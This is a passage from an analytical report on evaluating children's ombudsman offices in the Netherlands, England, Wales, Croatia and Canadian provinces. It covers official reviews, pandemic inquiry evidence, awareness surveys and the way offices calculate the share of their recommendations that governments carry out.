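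Interviewees' second explanation was the form of the proposal. One of the ombudsman's staff said that recommendations to municipalities or a particular profession had a better chance than those to national government, because some municipalities or professionals could start without waiting for the rest. It also helped if a proposal needed few decisions before people could begin. Someone from a children's rights organisation thought the office was strongest when it offered a concrete solution, but said the political moment also had to be right.

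The child package fits this description well, but part of its advantage may come from the number of public bodies that could adopt it. If every public body had a one in ten chance of adopting an idea within three years, a proposal to a single ministry would probably fail, but about 35 of 353 municipalities would adopt the same proposal. The office could report the second result as a success even though municipalities were no more receptive than the ministry.

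The evaluators could not test either explanation because the office had not kept track of what happened to its recommendations. They had sorted 57 publications by subject and by the body each one addressed. For instance, 24 made recommendations to a single public body and 23 to more than one. If they had also known the outcomes, they could have compared popular subjects with unpopular ones, and municipalities with ministries.

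### Recommendations that nobody followed up

The office had no systematic way of checking whether others acted on its conclusions, which the evaluators blamed on a lack of time and capacity. It published the reactions to some reports, including those on poverty and DNA, but not to most. For example, the state secretary for justice replied to a June 2013 report on family reunification within about three months, but the office did not publish the reply. Klep and colleagues found the same weakness in complaint reports. The office upheld the complaint at least in part in 21 of the 29 cases, but it paid too little attention to whether the bodies concerned followed its recommendations.

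It was often hard to tell whom a recommendation was for. The office named the recipient in a covering letter that it did not publish with the report, so outside readers sometimes had to work it out from the annual report. A journalist or member of parliament who wanted to press for an answer would not always have known whom to ask.

The evaluation relied on interviews largely because of the missing records. Without those records, nobody can calculate an implementation rate for these five years.

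Better follow-up need not have taken much work. The National Ombudsman, in the same organisation, told the evaluators that his own investigations ended with a round-table discussion among everyone involved, and that his staff checked on the recommendations after three months. That is long enough to find out whether a ministry has accepted a proposal, though too short for a new law. Bruning and colleagues recommended that the children's ombudsman pay more attention to follow-up and tie its results to clearly stated priorities.

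### Evidence up to 2026

The office's more recent publications give more detail about what happened next, though mostly through selected examples. The National Ombudsman's *Do what is necessary*, an English summary of the joint annual report for 2025, counts 1,866 requests to the children's ombudsman that year, 95 of them from children. It also describes how the office wrote to the social affairs ministry about "vlogging families", who earn their living by filming their daily lives. The state secretary then commissioned a study of the effects on children, and the government now plans to amend the law on working hours, raise fines and give parents better information.

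The order of events suggests that the letter mattered, but the office had also contributed to a television programme on the subject, and various studies had already warned of possible harm to children. This account comes from the office itself, and the plan has yet to become law. The case does fit the Leiden interviewees' theory, since the children are easy to sympathise with and the remedy is fairly concrete.

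Children in asylum centres have done less well. The children's ombudsman and the National Ombudsman reported on emergency accommodation in 2023. Two years later, conditions had still not improved enough, and the children's ombudsman wrote to a parliamentary committee. According to the annual report, the children received more attention in 2025 but no major improvements followed. The office has nothing to gain from this admission, which makes it more credible than a claim of success would be.

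According to the same annual report, the number of children not in school was still rising in 2025, despite years of effort. This casts doubt on one of the earlier successes, since people in the Leiden interviews had credited the office with putting these children on the political agenda. The number might have risen faster without the office, but political attention had not been enough to reduce it.

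The office has also returned to the subject of complaints in youth care. In spring 2016 the first ombudsman published a report on the right of young people in secure youth care to complain. Ten years later the office again reported problems with complaints, this time in residential youth care more broadly. In *Jeugdzorg* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 7 April, the minister responsible for youth care (Minister van Langdurige Zorg, Jeugd en Sport) called the new recommendations relevant and said that talks with the organisations involved had begun.

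The government now replies to the ombudsmen's annual reports in some detail. In a letter to parliament, it responded to the previous year's recommendations theme by theme and then to the subjects the children's ombudsman had raised (Kabinet, 2025). A researcher could use such replies to begin counting how many recommendations the government accepts each year, but not how many it carries out.

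## English reviews before and after the law of 2014

England allows a before-and-after comparison that the Dutch evaluators lacked. A 2010 review of its children's commissioner was unfavourable. Parliament strengthened the commissioner's powers in 2014, and a 2019 review was favourable. The new powers may not explain the difference, because the two reviews also differ in their methods, authors and criteria for success. Evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic casts further doubt on that explanation.

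### A few successes and a poor verdict

In July 2010 the education secretary, Michael Gove, appointed John Dunford to independently review the office, which was then five years old. The new coalition government was looking for public bodies to close and announced in October that it would close 192, so abolishing the office was a real possibility.

For his *Review of the Office of the Children's Commissioner (England)*, Dunford (2010) collected more than 200 formal responses from adults and 707 questionnaires from children and young people. He also held workshops with children, met dozens of organisations and visited the commissioners in the rest of the UK and Ireland. In addition, 176 adults answered an online survey question about how much impact the office had had on children's lives.

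| Impact on children's lives | Answers, of 176 |
|---|---|
| Significant | 9 |
| Quite significant | 21 |
| Some | 34 |
| Very little or none | 54 |
| Not sure | 58 |

Among the 118 people with an opinion, slightly more saw at least some impact than saw almost none. But the respondents had chosen to take part, and the largest group came from schools and colleges. Very few of the 60 headteachers who replied had dealt with the office, so their answers are better evidence of its reputation than of its effects.

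Only 156 of the 707 children had heard of the commissioner, and 60 of them could describe the role correctly. Dunford also cites school surveys by Ipsos MORI, a polling company, which put awareness among 11- to 16-year-olds at 11 percent in 2006 and 9 percent in the next two years. The Leiden evaluators later estimated awareness among Dutch pupils at about 50 percent.

The office did have some successes. People most often mentioned its work on Yarl's Wood, an immigration detention centre that held families. A social workers' association told the commissioner about a case there. He used his legal right of entry to visit, and reported that children were living in prison-like conditions. The coalition government then announced that it would stop detaining children for immigration purposes and close the centre's family unit.

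Dunford treats this decision as a result of the commissioner's report. The report probably contributed, since the right of entry let the commissioner see conditions that most campaigners could not inspect. But the government changed between the report and the decision, and the new ministers might have ended the practice anyway. Dunford does not try to separate these causes.

He also credits the office's campaign against placing children in adult psychiatric wards with changing the law. Another campaign opposed "mosquito" alarms, which shops installed to drive young people away with a high-pitched noise that only they can hear. Several supermarket chains and some local authorities and police forces stopped using them.

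Dunford nevertheless called the overall impact "disappointing", and the impact on the vast majority of children "negligible". He wrote that supporters kept giving him the same few examples, and that sceptics thought these were too little to show for nearly six years of work.

That is a demanding standard for an office that cost 24p per child a year. Its best work concerned small groups in serious trouble, such as children in detention or on adult wards. Even if the office helped get a few hundred children out of detention, the effect on the average child in England would be close to zero. Dunford's conclusion about the office's effect on most children could therefore be right even if the office helped a few children a great deal.

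### Whether the law was to blame

Dunford blamed the result largely on the office's limited remit and its failure to establish credibility with government. The Children Act 2004 required the commissioner to promote awareness of children's views and interests, but not to promote and protect their rights. Many people told Dunford that this gave the commissioner less authority than counterparts elsewhere.

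They also complained that the commissioner lacked independence. The commissioner had to consult the education secretary before holding an inquiry, and the education secretary could order an inquiry or decline to publish its report. ENOC, the European network, excluded the English office at the time, partly for this reason.

But Dunford found no case in which ministers had interfered. The closest was the government's refusal to provide extra money for a formal inquiry. He concluded that the worries rested "more on perception than reality". He still recommended greater independence, because people will not easily trust a commissioner they think of as the government's employee. If he was right, changing the law would help mainly by improving the office's reputation.

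Dunford also criticised the office's own conduct. Outsiders could not see how it chose its priorities, and some of its statements to the media lacked supporting evidence. After it renamed itself "11 Million", many people thought it looked like just another children's charity. The office could have corrected these problems without a new law.

The UK government's press release announcing the review, *Review of the Children's Commissioner for England* (6 December 2010), gave the Commissioner's limited remit as the main cause of the office's weak impact and mentioned the need for better evidence only as an additional recommendation. This made the problem look more legal than it does in Dunford's chapter on impact.

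Dunford also thought that the commissioners in Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland had similar powers and resources to England's but more influence, because they knew their subject and backed up what they said. If he was right, weak powers can't explain why England's commissioner had less influence.

The comparison has problems, though. An international study that Dunford commissioned and printed as an appendix describes Northern Ireland's commissioner as having the strongest powers in the UK and England's the weakest. His figures show that the other three offices had between £1.30 and £3.74 per child, several times as much as England's. He judged their standing from visits to the offices and meetings with the officials responsible for them. Three years later, Imanian found that Northern Ireland's office also had critics at home.

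### What parliament changed

The children's minister accepted Dunford's recommendations in principle within a week of receiving them (Teather, 2010, *House of Commons Hansard Ministerial Statements for 06 Dec 2010*), but legislation took more than three years. According to the official notes on *Part 6* of the Children and Families Act 2014, that part implements his review.

The Act made promoting and protecting children's rights the commissioner's main function. It gave the commissioner more power to advise on new policies and to assess how they would affect those rights. The government and local services now had to respond formally to the commissioner's concerns, and the office would present its annual report to parliament. The office also took over the work of the Children's Rights Director, who had spoken for children in care and others living away from home.

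Parliament did not give the commissioner power to enforce recommendations. Dunford had advised against it because he thought it wrong for an outside body to impose its judgement on the people responsible for a policy or service. As evidence that persuasion could work, he pointed to the Local Government Ombudsman, who handles complaints about councils in England. That ombudsman cannot enforce his recommendations either, yet councils and others follow almost all of them.

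A high rate of compliance in individual complaints is weak evidence of how often a government will adopt the policies a children's commissioner recommends. A council can often settle a complaint with an apology, a payment or a new decision, whereas a new policy for all children may require a large sum of money from ministers and a vote in parliament.

### The education department's favourable review

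The Department for Education's *Tailored Review Report on the Office of the Children's Commissioner* (2019) is much more positive. It concluded that the office spoke with authority and continued to influence policy. In a foreword, the children's minister, Nadhim Zahawi, said he was pleased that the review supported his view that the office shaped policy and improved children's lives.

The reviewers worked in the same department as the officials who oversaw the office, but in a separate team. The department also funded the office. Zahawi and a Cabinet Office team had to clear the report. Its main purpose was to check whether the office was still necessary and well run, and the reviewers described their assessment of effectiveness as "light touch".

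The reviewers' best example was the office's work on stability, meaning how often children in care have to change home, school or social worker. The department had no standard measure of stability. According to the reviewers, the office's work informed discussions with the minister, and the department then set up a National Stability Forum. The reviewers also mentioned debates about school exclusions and children in detention, and praised the office's teaching resources on social media.

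The stability work is a believable case of agenda-setting, because the office supplied a measure the department lacked and officials there were well placed to know whether they had used it. But the reviewers do not report what the forum decided or whether children in care moved less often afterwards. None of the examples in their section on shaping debate is a new law, and English law had not changed on some long-standing issues, such as whether parents may smack their children.

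The reviewers acknowledged some of these limits. They found it hard to see a "line of sight" from the office's work to its results, partly because the commissioner also advised ministers in private. They recommended that the office use more tangible evidence to show parliament what it had achieved. They also thought that, about five years after the Act became law, officials were missing chances to use the office's expertise, possibly because they misunderstood its role and powers.

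### Why the two reviews can't be compared directly

| | Review of 2010 | Review of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | An outsider whom the education secretary appointed | A team in the education department |
| Time for the work | Five months | Two months planned |
| Evidence from adults | Over 200 responses and many meetings | The office, the department and 13 outside stakeholders invited to contribute |
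| Evidence from children | 707 questionnaires and several workshops | None listed |
| Commissioner | Al Aynsley-Green, then Maggie Atkinson | Anne Longfield |
| Office's latest annual spending | £3.03 million | £2.47 million |

The biggest obstacle to comparing the reviews is that the reviewers used different standards. Dunford asked how much the office had affected children's lives and was unimpressed because most children had noticed no effect. The department's team asked an easier question, whether the office was shaping debate and policy. Given its record on psychiatric wards and immigration detention, the office might have passed the department's test in 2010, and it might have failed Dunford's in 2019.

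The department could have reduced this problem by asking Dunford's survey question again. A fall from 31 percent to, say, 10 percent in the share of respondents who saw very little or no impact would at least have suggested a better reputation, though the respondents would again have been self-selected. The office's own targets were no substitute, because Dunford found that they were vague or measured activity, and changed from year to year.

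The reviewers' positions may also have affected their verdicts. Dunford was recommending a new model and had reason to stress the failings of the old one. A favourable finding also reflected well on the department, which had taken the reform through parliament and paid for the office. I trust Dunford's review more on impact because he asked many more people and published their criticisms.

The effects of the change of commissioner are just as hard to separate from those of the change in the law. Longfield took over in March 2015, about a year after the Act, and reorganised the office around data and communications. The reorganisation answered some of Dunford's criticisms, but a commissioner could have done it under the old law. Who holds the office matters a great deal because the commissioner is legally the institution. In a statement to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the Children's Commissioner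 for England (2025) could not fully answer some questions about Longfield's term.

Atkinson was commissioner both before and after the Act, so a researcher could compare her results under the old and new powers without the effect of a change of commissioner. But she had only about a year under the new law, which is very little time for a policy to change.

Increased funding is a less likely explanation for any improvement. The office's annual spending fell by nearly a fifth between 2009–10 and 2017–18, even before adjusting for inflation, while it took on extra work for children in care. The office may have spent its money better, since Dunford had criticised its expensive premises in central London and it later moved into a departmental building.

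The most direct test would be to examine the results of using the new powers. The duty to respond formally should have left a record of which concerns the government accepted, but the department's reviewers do not report how many it accepted. They also urged the office to make more strategic use of assessments of how policies affect children's rights, which suggests that it had not yet gained much from that power. The two reviews are consistent with stronger powers having helped, but they provide almost no evidence that they did.

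### What happened in the pandemic

The pandemic tested the office under its new powers, as ministers made unusually large decisions about children. Longfield told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, how ministers had treated her advice.

In *Witness Statement*, Longfield (2025) says that she met senior officials every fortnight, the children's minister every month and the education secretary every six weeks. Her office produced 30 reports during the pandemic, and ministers or officials briefed her before most major announcements affecting children.

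The children's minister telephoned Longfield at about 5pm on 18 March 2020, the day the government announced that schools would close, to tell her what it had decided. She says nobody had consulted her on planning for closures or on how to keep child protection going. She asked the government to fund a survey of children's views, as the Welsh government had done, but it did not agree. She also objected when shops and theme parks reopened before schools had fully reopened.

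Longfield adds that even before the pandemic, the government did not routinely treat the commissioner's advice as vital to most of its decisions about children. Yet in those same years, the department's reviewers found that her office was shaping policy. Both could be right if the office influenced particular subjects, such as stability, but had little say in the largest decisions.

Her statement does include some successes. The Coronavirus Act 2020 allowed the authorities to detain people, including children, for up to 14 days on public health grounds. They did not need the consent of a parent or carer and only had to take "reasonable steps" to inform one. Longfield asked for stronger protections, a time limit for telling parents and data on every child detained. The government then confirmed that officers could use these powers on a child only when a parent, carer or legal guardian was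 present.

We can follow this case from the commissioner's request to an official answer about the law, which is further than we can follow most of the examples in either review. But Longfield describes the answer as a clarification, so the government may only have explained what the Act already required. She has no record of any child being detained under this power. That could mean the safeguard worked, or that officers would never have used the power on children anyway.

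Longfield also asked the National Health Service to reconsider moving health visitors, who check on babies at home, into emergency work. Most had returned to their normal jobs by the autumn. Her request may have helped, but the first wave of infections had also passed by then.

Her office had also produced profiles of vulnerable children in each area to help councils decide where to send support. She understood that some councils had used the profiles, but acknowledged that she had no evidence that any did so during the pandemic.

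As a former commissioner, Longfield has an interest in showing that ministers, rather than her office, were at fault. However, the other UK commissioners' evidence supports her main point. The Northern Ireland Commissioner for Children and Young People's *Closing Written Submissions* (2026) cite testimony that governments failed to consult any of the four commissioners. Northern Ireland's commissioner had the strongest powers in the UK, according to Dunford's international study, but still reported little or no engagement throughout the crisis.

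Accounts of Wales conflict. The same submissions say that its commissioner was also left out, whereas Longfield says that Welsh ministers sought the commissioner's views systematically. The Welsh government's lawyer, who was defending its record, told the Inquiry that regular consultation and the country's legal framework had led to different decisions in some cases. The two accounts could both be right if ministers ignored the commissioner at first and consulted the office later.

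One policy that did differ was the "rule of six", a limit on the size of social gatherings. England applied it to children, while Wales and Scotland exempted them, as the BBC's *Error to open pubs not schools, Covid inquiry told* reported. But Scottish ministers had not consulted their commissioner about closing schools, according to the Northern Ireland submissions, so the exemption is not good evidence that consultation caused the difference in policy.

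According to the Children's Rights Alliance for England's *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, the Inquiry's November 2025 report on political decision-making found that governments had failed to anticipate harm to children and had not adequately assessed the impact of their decisions. These findings support Longfield's wider complaint about ministers' priorities, but they do not show how much difference her advice made or would have made. The Inquiry's separate report on children had not appeared by early December 2026.

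The November 2025 report also recommended making children's rights impact assessments a legal requirement. These are structured checks of how a decision could help or harm children, carried out before it is made. Dunford had wanted the commissioner to assess proposed legislation in this way, and the 2014 Act gave the office power to do so. Longfield says that the Welsh government produced several assessments during the pandemic, including one on closing schools, and that the UK government did not take the same approach.

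According to Just for Kids Law's *Government Rejects Covid Inquiry Recommendation on Statutory Child Rights Impact Assessments*, making these assessments statutory was the inquiry report's only recommendation specifically about children. In its response in March 2026, the UK government acknowledged that the impact on children had not been taken seriously enough. But in June the children's minister told parliament that the government did not intend to legislate for the assessments at that time (MacAlister, 2026, *Covid-19 Inquiry*). The commissioner can still assess how a policy would affect children, but ministers in England have no general legal duty to do so before they decide.

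## Two outside evaluations, in Wales and Croatia

Dunford thought the Welsh commissioner had more influence than England's. Two years earlier, the Welsh commissioner's office had commissioned a group of young people and academics in Wales to find out how much difference the commissioner made. They questioned children and the professionals who work with them. Croatia's ombudsperson for children also commissioned an outside evaluation of her office's first five years, but those evaluators relied almost entirely on the office's own records and staff.

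### Young people as researchers

Wales appointed the UK's first children's commissioner, Peter Clarke, in 2001, after an inquiry into abuse in children's homes had found that nobody listened to the children who complained. Clarke wanted an honest evaluation in which children took part. No outside funder would pay for it, so he used his own budget to finance a small project at Swansea University, which ran from 2005 to 2008. He fell ill in January 2006 and died a year later, so the researchers mostly observed the office without him.

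Cook, France and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the Children's Commissioner for Wales*, report that the young members, aged 12 to 22 at the start, helped to appoint the university's researcher. They then chose what to study, tested the questionnaires, carried out some of the interviews and analysed the answers with the adults. Eight of them were also among the eleven co-authors when Thomas, Cook and colleagues (2010) published the journal version under the same title.

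The young evaluators were good judges of whether a workshop or leaflet made sense to people their age. After watching the commissioner's staff at events, they rated the staff an average of 3.3 out of 4 for communicating with children, but only 2.8 for suiting the event to the children's ages. Their age gave them no special insight into why a minister had changed a policy, so they had to interview adults about that.

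The group also surveyed pupils aged 7 to 16 in eight local authorities, in two successive school years.

| | 2006–07 | 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who answered | 1,373 | 1,155 |
| Had heard of the commissioner | 13% | 8% |
| Had met the commissioner or his team | 2% | 3% |
| Recognised the commissioner's logo | 4% | 5% |
| Recognised the logo of Childline, a telephone helpline | 42% | 50% |
| Knew that children have rights | 59% | 60% |

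Cook and colleagues had expected similar results in both years, and found them on most questions. Fewer pupils had heard of the commissioner in the second year, and the researchers suspected this was because the office was seldom in the news after Clarke fell ill. Nine of the 62 classes also dropped out between the two surveys. Because the survey covered whole classes, a few classes that the office had recently visited could have raised the first year's figure.

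Knowledge of children's rights did not fall when knowledge of the commissioner did. In the first year, at least 46 percent of pupils knew that children have rights but had not heard of him, so they had probably learned about rights from someone else. The office may still have helped indirectly, for instance by reaching their teachers.

The group doubted that every child could know of the commissioner, and suggested that every child should at least have a friend who did. If 8 percent of children know of the office and a child has ten friends, the chance that at least one of them knows is about 57 percent. With 21 percent awareness, the chance would be about 90 percent. The true figures would be lower, because friends often share a classroom and tend to know the same things.

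A young person told the researchers about a boy who had confided to one such friend, an older pupil on the school bus, that a teacher was bullying him. She knew about the commissioner's advice line and sat with him while he called. The office contacted the school, which led to the teacher's suspension. But this seems to have been unusual. Adults made most of the calls to the office, and a free number, launched with a lot of publicity in May 2007, did not seem to bring in more calls from children.

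### What professionals and officials in Wales saw

To learn about policy, the group interviewed 67 people who worked with or for children, such as social workers, teachers and charity staff. It also interviewed 13 "key players", including three members of the Welsh Assembly and two civil servants.

Most people in both groups thought life had improved for children in Wales, at least partly because of the commissioner, and that his team was persistent. But they did not think Welsh organisations were good at acting on his recommendations, and the professionals often said that good policies had not changed practice.

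Some of these professionals knew little about the office. The researchers rated each one's understanding of its work on a five-point scale. Staff of advocacy charities, which help children to complain and be heard, averaged 5, while social services staff averaged 2.55 and youth offending teams 2. A social worker who barely knows what the commissioner does is poorly placed to credit him with improvements in children's homes, even though she may know very well whether the homes have improved.

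The interviewees and the researchers disagreed about advocacy services. Many interviewees listed them among the subjects the office had taken up with little result, along with child poverty, mental health services and school toilets. Cook and colleagues, who had also read the office's reports and planning documents, concluded that the office had made a difference on advocacy and complaints. Both could be right if the authorities had changed their plans but few children had yet received more help. The researchers still called for the independent national advocacy service that the commissioner had recommended.

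Clarke campaigned about school toilets because children had told him they were important, although some adults disagreed. Children therefore influenced the office's agenda, but many interviewees could not see that the campaign had achieved much.

The government declined the researchers' request to interview ministers, who could have said most about the office's effect on policy. The researchers had especially wanted to speak to those who had helped to appoint Clarke. The office thought it wrong for the researchers to contact the children it had helped. It supplied a few names near the end of the evaluation, and the researchers met one young person.

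The Welsh group had begun to trace individual policy issues, asking how each one arose, what the commissioner and others did, and what resulted. Melton had studied Norway's office in a similar way. But the Welsh group ran short of time and money, and it recommended further research on the commissioner's effect on policy. It acknowledged that it was sometimes hard to tell whether the commissioner or someone else had brought about a change.

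*The role and impact of independent children's rights institutions in the UK* (Thomas, 2011) discussed practical and methodological difficulties in assessing impact. In Wales, most of the practical difficulties came from limited money, unwilling ministers and the commissioner's ill health. Even without these problems, the researchers would have lacked a counterfactual. Thomas expected demands for evidence to grow as the offices became more ambitious and public money became scarcer.

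The Welsh government soon commissioned a review from Mike Shooter. Its six subjects included impact and value for money, according to Welsh Icons' *Call for Evidence as Review begins into Role of Children's Commissioner*. Shooter asked professionals, parents and carers for their views. He reported in December 2014, and the minister responsible, Griffiths (2014), promised a fuller response to his recommendations in the new year. The following July, Griffiths (2015) described the recommendations as ways to strengthen the commissioner's position. The review therefore contributed mainly to the debate about the office's role and powers, much like Dunford's in England.

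During the pandemic, a later Children's Commissioner for Wales opened a formal review of the Welsh government, the office's first of its kind. She explained that she had offered evidence and recommendations on home education and independent schools, but that the situation "remains the same". She had a reason to stress the government's inaction, since she was justifying the review, but she was also admitting that her own office had failed to persuade it.

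The newest evaluation, *The Children's Commissioner for Wales three-year strategy* (Stones and Newbury, 2026), covers April 2023 to July 2025. It assesses the office against priorities from a survey and against the commissioner's own commitments, which include being a "Truth Teller" and a "Challenger". Both roles describe the office's activity rather than its effects.

### Croatia's proposals and cases

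Croatia's parliament created its ombudsperson for children in 2003. Five years later the office chose a group of experts to evaluate it, gave each of them one or two questions, and suggested sources such as the law, its annual reports and its files. The experts included a member of the UN Committee, two law professors and Trond Waage, who started UNICEF's global study. The office published their answers as separate chapters of *Evaluation of the Institution of the Ombudsperson for Children* (Vučković Šahović, Smerdel and colleagues, 2009). The experts reported no interviews with children or with the officials who had received the office's advice.

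Vlasta Vizek Vidović and Antonija Žižak wrote the most useful chapter on law and policy. The office gave them a list of the proposals it made on 26 laws and other regulations between 2003 and mid-2008.

| Outcome | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Accepted in full | 24 |
| Accepted in part | 1 |
| Still under consideration | 24 |
| Rejected | 39 |

They gave the total as 86, although these outcomes add up to 88. Of the 64 proposals that had received a decision, about 39 percent succeeded at least in part. These figures are much better evidence than the achievements European offices listed in the 2012 survey, because they include failures.

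Vizek Vidović and Žižak could not judge whether the result was good because they had no figures for other organisations' proposals. Even with those figures, the reason for any difference would be uncertain. If parliament had accepted only 20 percent of charities' proposals, for example, that might be because the office was more persuasive or because it asked for smaller changes. The count also gives a wording correction the same weight as a new right.

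The evidence on individual cases relies more on the office's own staff. The office had received 2,199 new cases by the end of 2007. Its staff selected 77 cases from 2004 to 2008, using quotas for different types of problem, and assessed the results themselves. They judged that their recommendations had been fully accepted in 48 percent of these cases, partially or reluctantly accepted in 18 percent, and accepted only formally, with no action afterwards, in 15 percent.

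The staff were fully satisfied with the results in 39 percent of the cases, partly satisfied in 35 percent and dissatisfied in 26 percent. Vizek Vidović and Žižak combined the first two figures and reported satisfaction in 74 percent. The quotas ensured a mix of problems, but within each type staff could still have favoured cases that went well. The share of disappointing results suggests that they did not pick only successes. The office had no information on the families' satisfaction in 57 percent of the cases, so their views are much less clear.

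Some of the experts' verdicts were far more favourable than these figures. Dubravka Hrabar, a professor of family law who read the office's annual reports, concluded that it had achieved "full efficiency". Waage spoke of "brilliant results in all areas". Yet the reports that Hrabar summarised describe many unanswered letters. In 2007, for example, the Croatian Olympic Committee answered none of the office's questions, and most of the office's interventions on children's health received no final reply. Hrabar also took the length of the 2007 report, 261 pages, as a sign of growing activity, although the 2004 report was already 260 pages long.

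Waage's indicators of success, like UNICEF's, mostly described the office itself. He had a serious criticism on one of them, independence, because the law allowed parliament to dismiss the ombudsperson if it did not accept her annual report.

### Where the Croatian staff disagreed

The staff were more critical of their office than most of the outsiders were. In May 2008, eleven of them answered an anonymous questionnaire about the office's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. They valued its independence, its mix of professions and its right to demand information. But they complained that other public bodies often ignored even simple recommendations and rejected its proposals without explanation.

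They also blamed themselves. They thought lawmakers respected their opinions on draft laws but often left them out because the office had responded at the last minute. The list of 39 rejections does not show this. The explanation may also be too kind to the lawmakers, and only someone on their side could say whether they would have accepted the same proposals a month earlier.

The experts and the staff also disagreed about the rise in new cases, from 405 in 2006 to 847 in 2007. Several of the experts took it as a sign that people knew and trusted the office. The staff said more callers were unhappy with another public body but had no violation of children's rights to report. One wrote that telephone advice took up almost half of their working time, which left less for children who really needed protection. The staff also wanted more time for draft laws, so the rise in cases may have reduced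 the office's influence on legislation.

### What each informant can know

| Informant | Well placed to report | Evidence in Wales | Evidence in Croatia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Whether they know and trust the office | Two school surveys | None |
| The office's staff | Their effort and their access to decision-makers | Discussions with staff | 11 questionnaires and 77 assessed cases |
| Outside professionals | Whether services have changed | 67 interviews | None |
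| Officials and ministers | Whether advice altered a decision | Two civil servants | None |

Both evaluations were therefore weakest on the office's effect on government decisions. An official who worked on a bill can say whether a clause was already there when the commissioner's letter arrived, and dated drafts can confirm it. Children can't know this, and the office's staff often don't. Officials' accounts can be unreliable too, since a minister may present a commissioner's idea as his own or praise a popular commissioner out of politeness.

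Children's awareness of an ombudsman can't substitute for evidence that the office changed law or policy. In Wales, awareness was 8 to 13 percent, about as low as among slightly older pupils in England, although Dunford considered the Welsh office more influential. About half of Dutch pupils had heard of their ombudsman, but that doesn't show that the Dutch office changed more laws.

Making children aware of an ombudsperson takes different work from changing the law. The Children's Commissioner for Wales' *Ambassadors Evaluation* summarises a study by Rhian Barrance of Cardiff University, who found that a pupil ambassador scheme had made children more aware of the commissioner's role. An ombudsperson who proposes a new law has to persuade a much smaller group of officials and politicians. The Croatian office, for example, persuaded the country's bar association to support free legal aid for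 all children in child maintenance cases, which could benefit children who have never heard of the ombudsperson.

Awareness matters more for individual complaints, because a child who has never heard of the office can't ask it for help. An adult can ask on the child's behalf, but may not know about the problem or may be causing it. Children had reported the problem themselves in only five of the cases that the Croatian staff selected.

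## Canadian provinces that count the recommendations carried out

Croatia's evaluators used a single list of proposals and their outcomes. Two Canadian offices have repeatedly published counts of the recommendations carried out, so we can also see what happens to a recommendation in later years.

Canada has no national children's ombudsperson. Nine provinces and two territories had one when Hunter (2017) compared the offices in *Canadian Child and Youth Advocates*. Most of these governments had created or strengthened their offices after tragedies involving children in state care or custody. Many of the recommendations below concern child protection, foster care and mental health services.

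The office in Newfoundland and Labrador reports that 87 percent of its recommendations have been implemented, while British Columbia's office reports that 74 percent of its recommendations are incomplete, delayed or stagnant. At least part of this difference comes from how the two offices count.

### How an office arrives at a rate

An implementation rate depends on how the office words and groups its demands, as well as on what the government does. A ministry can finish "review the training of foster carers" in a few months, but it may never finish "ensure that all foster carers are well trained". The office can also put four demands into one recommendation or make four separate ones. If the ministry meets three of the demands, the office would count three recommendations as complete if they were separate and none if they were combined.

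In both provinces, the evidence on whether recommendations have been carried out comes mainly from the ministries and agencies that are supposed to act. They know what they have done but have a reason to exaggerate it. The office that judges their evidence isn't neutral either, because it wrote the recommendations. It could be tempted to report a high rate, which makes it look effective, or a low one, which puts pressure on the government.

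The date of the count matters because public bodies have had more time to carry out older recommendations. The Office of the Auditor General of British Columbia's *Annual Follow-up Report* (2025) sorts recommendations into complete and not complete. Public bodies had completed 23 of the 28 recommendations from the office's 2020 audits and 24 of the 44 from its 2021 audits. The extra year may account for part of that gap.

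The office must also decide how to count recommendations that have been only partly carried out. Suppose ministries have fully carried out 12 of an office's 40 recommendations, done most of the work on 8, started on 12 and done nothing about the other 8.

| What counts as implemented | Recommendations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only full implementation | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Full implementation or most of the work | 20 of 40 | 50% |
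| Any progress | 32 of 40 | 80% |

The office could truthfully announce that the government had acted on 80 percent of its recommendations or had carried out only 30 percent. It could also change which recommendations it counts. If ten of the 40 were less than a year old and none of those was finished, leaving them out would raise the share carried out from 30 to 40 percent.

### Newfoundland and Labrador's 87 percent

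The Office of the Child and Youth Advocate Newfoundland and Labrador's *Status Report on Recommendations 2023-24* (2025) covers all 267 recommendations the office made between its opening in 2002 and 31 March 2024. The office judged that 233 (87.27 percent) were implemented, 33 (12.36 percent) were partially implemented and one was not implemented. The advocate's introduction gives 34 as partially implemented, but this is an error, since the office's table and percentage both match 33, and 34 would make the total 268.

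The office's rule for full implementation is fairly strict. If a recommendation involves several bodies, the office rates it as partially implemented until all of them have finished. In November 2023, the province released an online course on Indigenous history for its civil servants. The office still rated the recommendation behind the course as partially implemented, because the office had also asked for more advanced training for staff who work directly with Indigenous communities.

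The partial group, though, includes both work that has barely begun and work that is nearly finished, which helps explain why only one of the 267 recommendations counts as not implemented. That recommendation was for an audit of children's long-term placements outside the home.

The long period also raises the rate. Of the 267 recommendations, 184 come from reports on which nothing remains to be done. The other 83 come from eleven reports published between 2016 and 2021, and the office rated 49 of those recommendations, or 59 percent, as implemented. This lower figure understates recent performance, because a report leaves this group when its last recommendation is finished. But if the office made ten new recommendations and the government ignored them all, the cumulative rate would fall only from 87 to 84 percent.

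Many of the unfinished recommendations ask for large changes or for cooperation between public bodies. Sixteen of the 33 come from a 2019 review of child protection for Inuit children, whose recommendations included more preventive help, more Inuit staff and action on housing and food. Three more come from a report on chronic school absence and require government departments, school districts and health authorities to agree on what each will do.

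According to its web page *Status Reports on Recommendations*, the office asks for an update every year until a recommendation has been addressed. If a department later dropped the new policy or stopped paying for it, the recommendation could still count as implemented.

### British Columbia's 74 percent

The 74 percent figure for British Columbia comes from *Recommendations Monitoring*, a page on the Representative for Children and Youth's website. The page gives no date for the figure and doesn't specify which recommendations it covers.

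The figure probably comes from the office's summary for April 2023 to March 2024, in which the Representative for Children and Youth assessed 72 recommendations from ten reports published between 2017 and 2022. She rated 15 percent as complete and found substantial progress on 11 percent, some progress on 39 percent and none on 35 percent. The last two groups add up to 74 percent. If so, the figure describes the situation in spring 2024 and leaves out the recommendations with substantial progress. Counting those would raise the incomplete share to 85 percent.

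The share of completed recommendations had hardly changed from 14 percent a year earlier, but the newer count included nine recommendations the office was assessing for the first time. Among the 63 that appeared in both years, the number completed rose from 9 to 11, and the number with no progress fell from 25 to 17. The overall share therefore somewhat understated the government's progress, although 40 of the 54 recommendations that were unfinished a year earlier still had the same rating.

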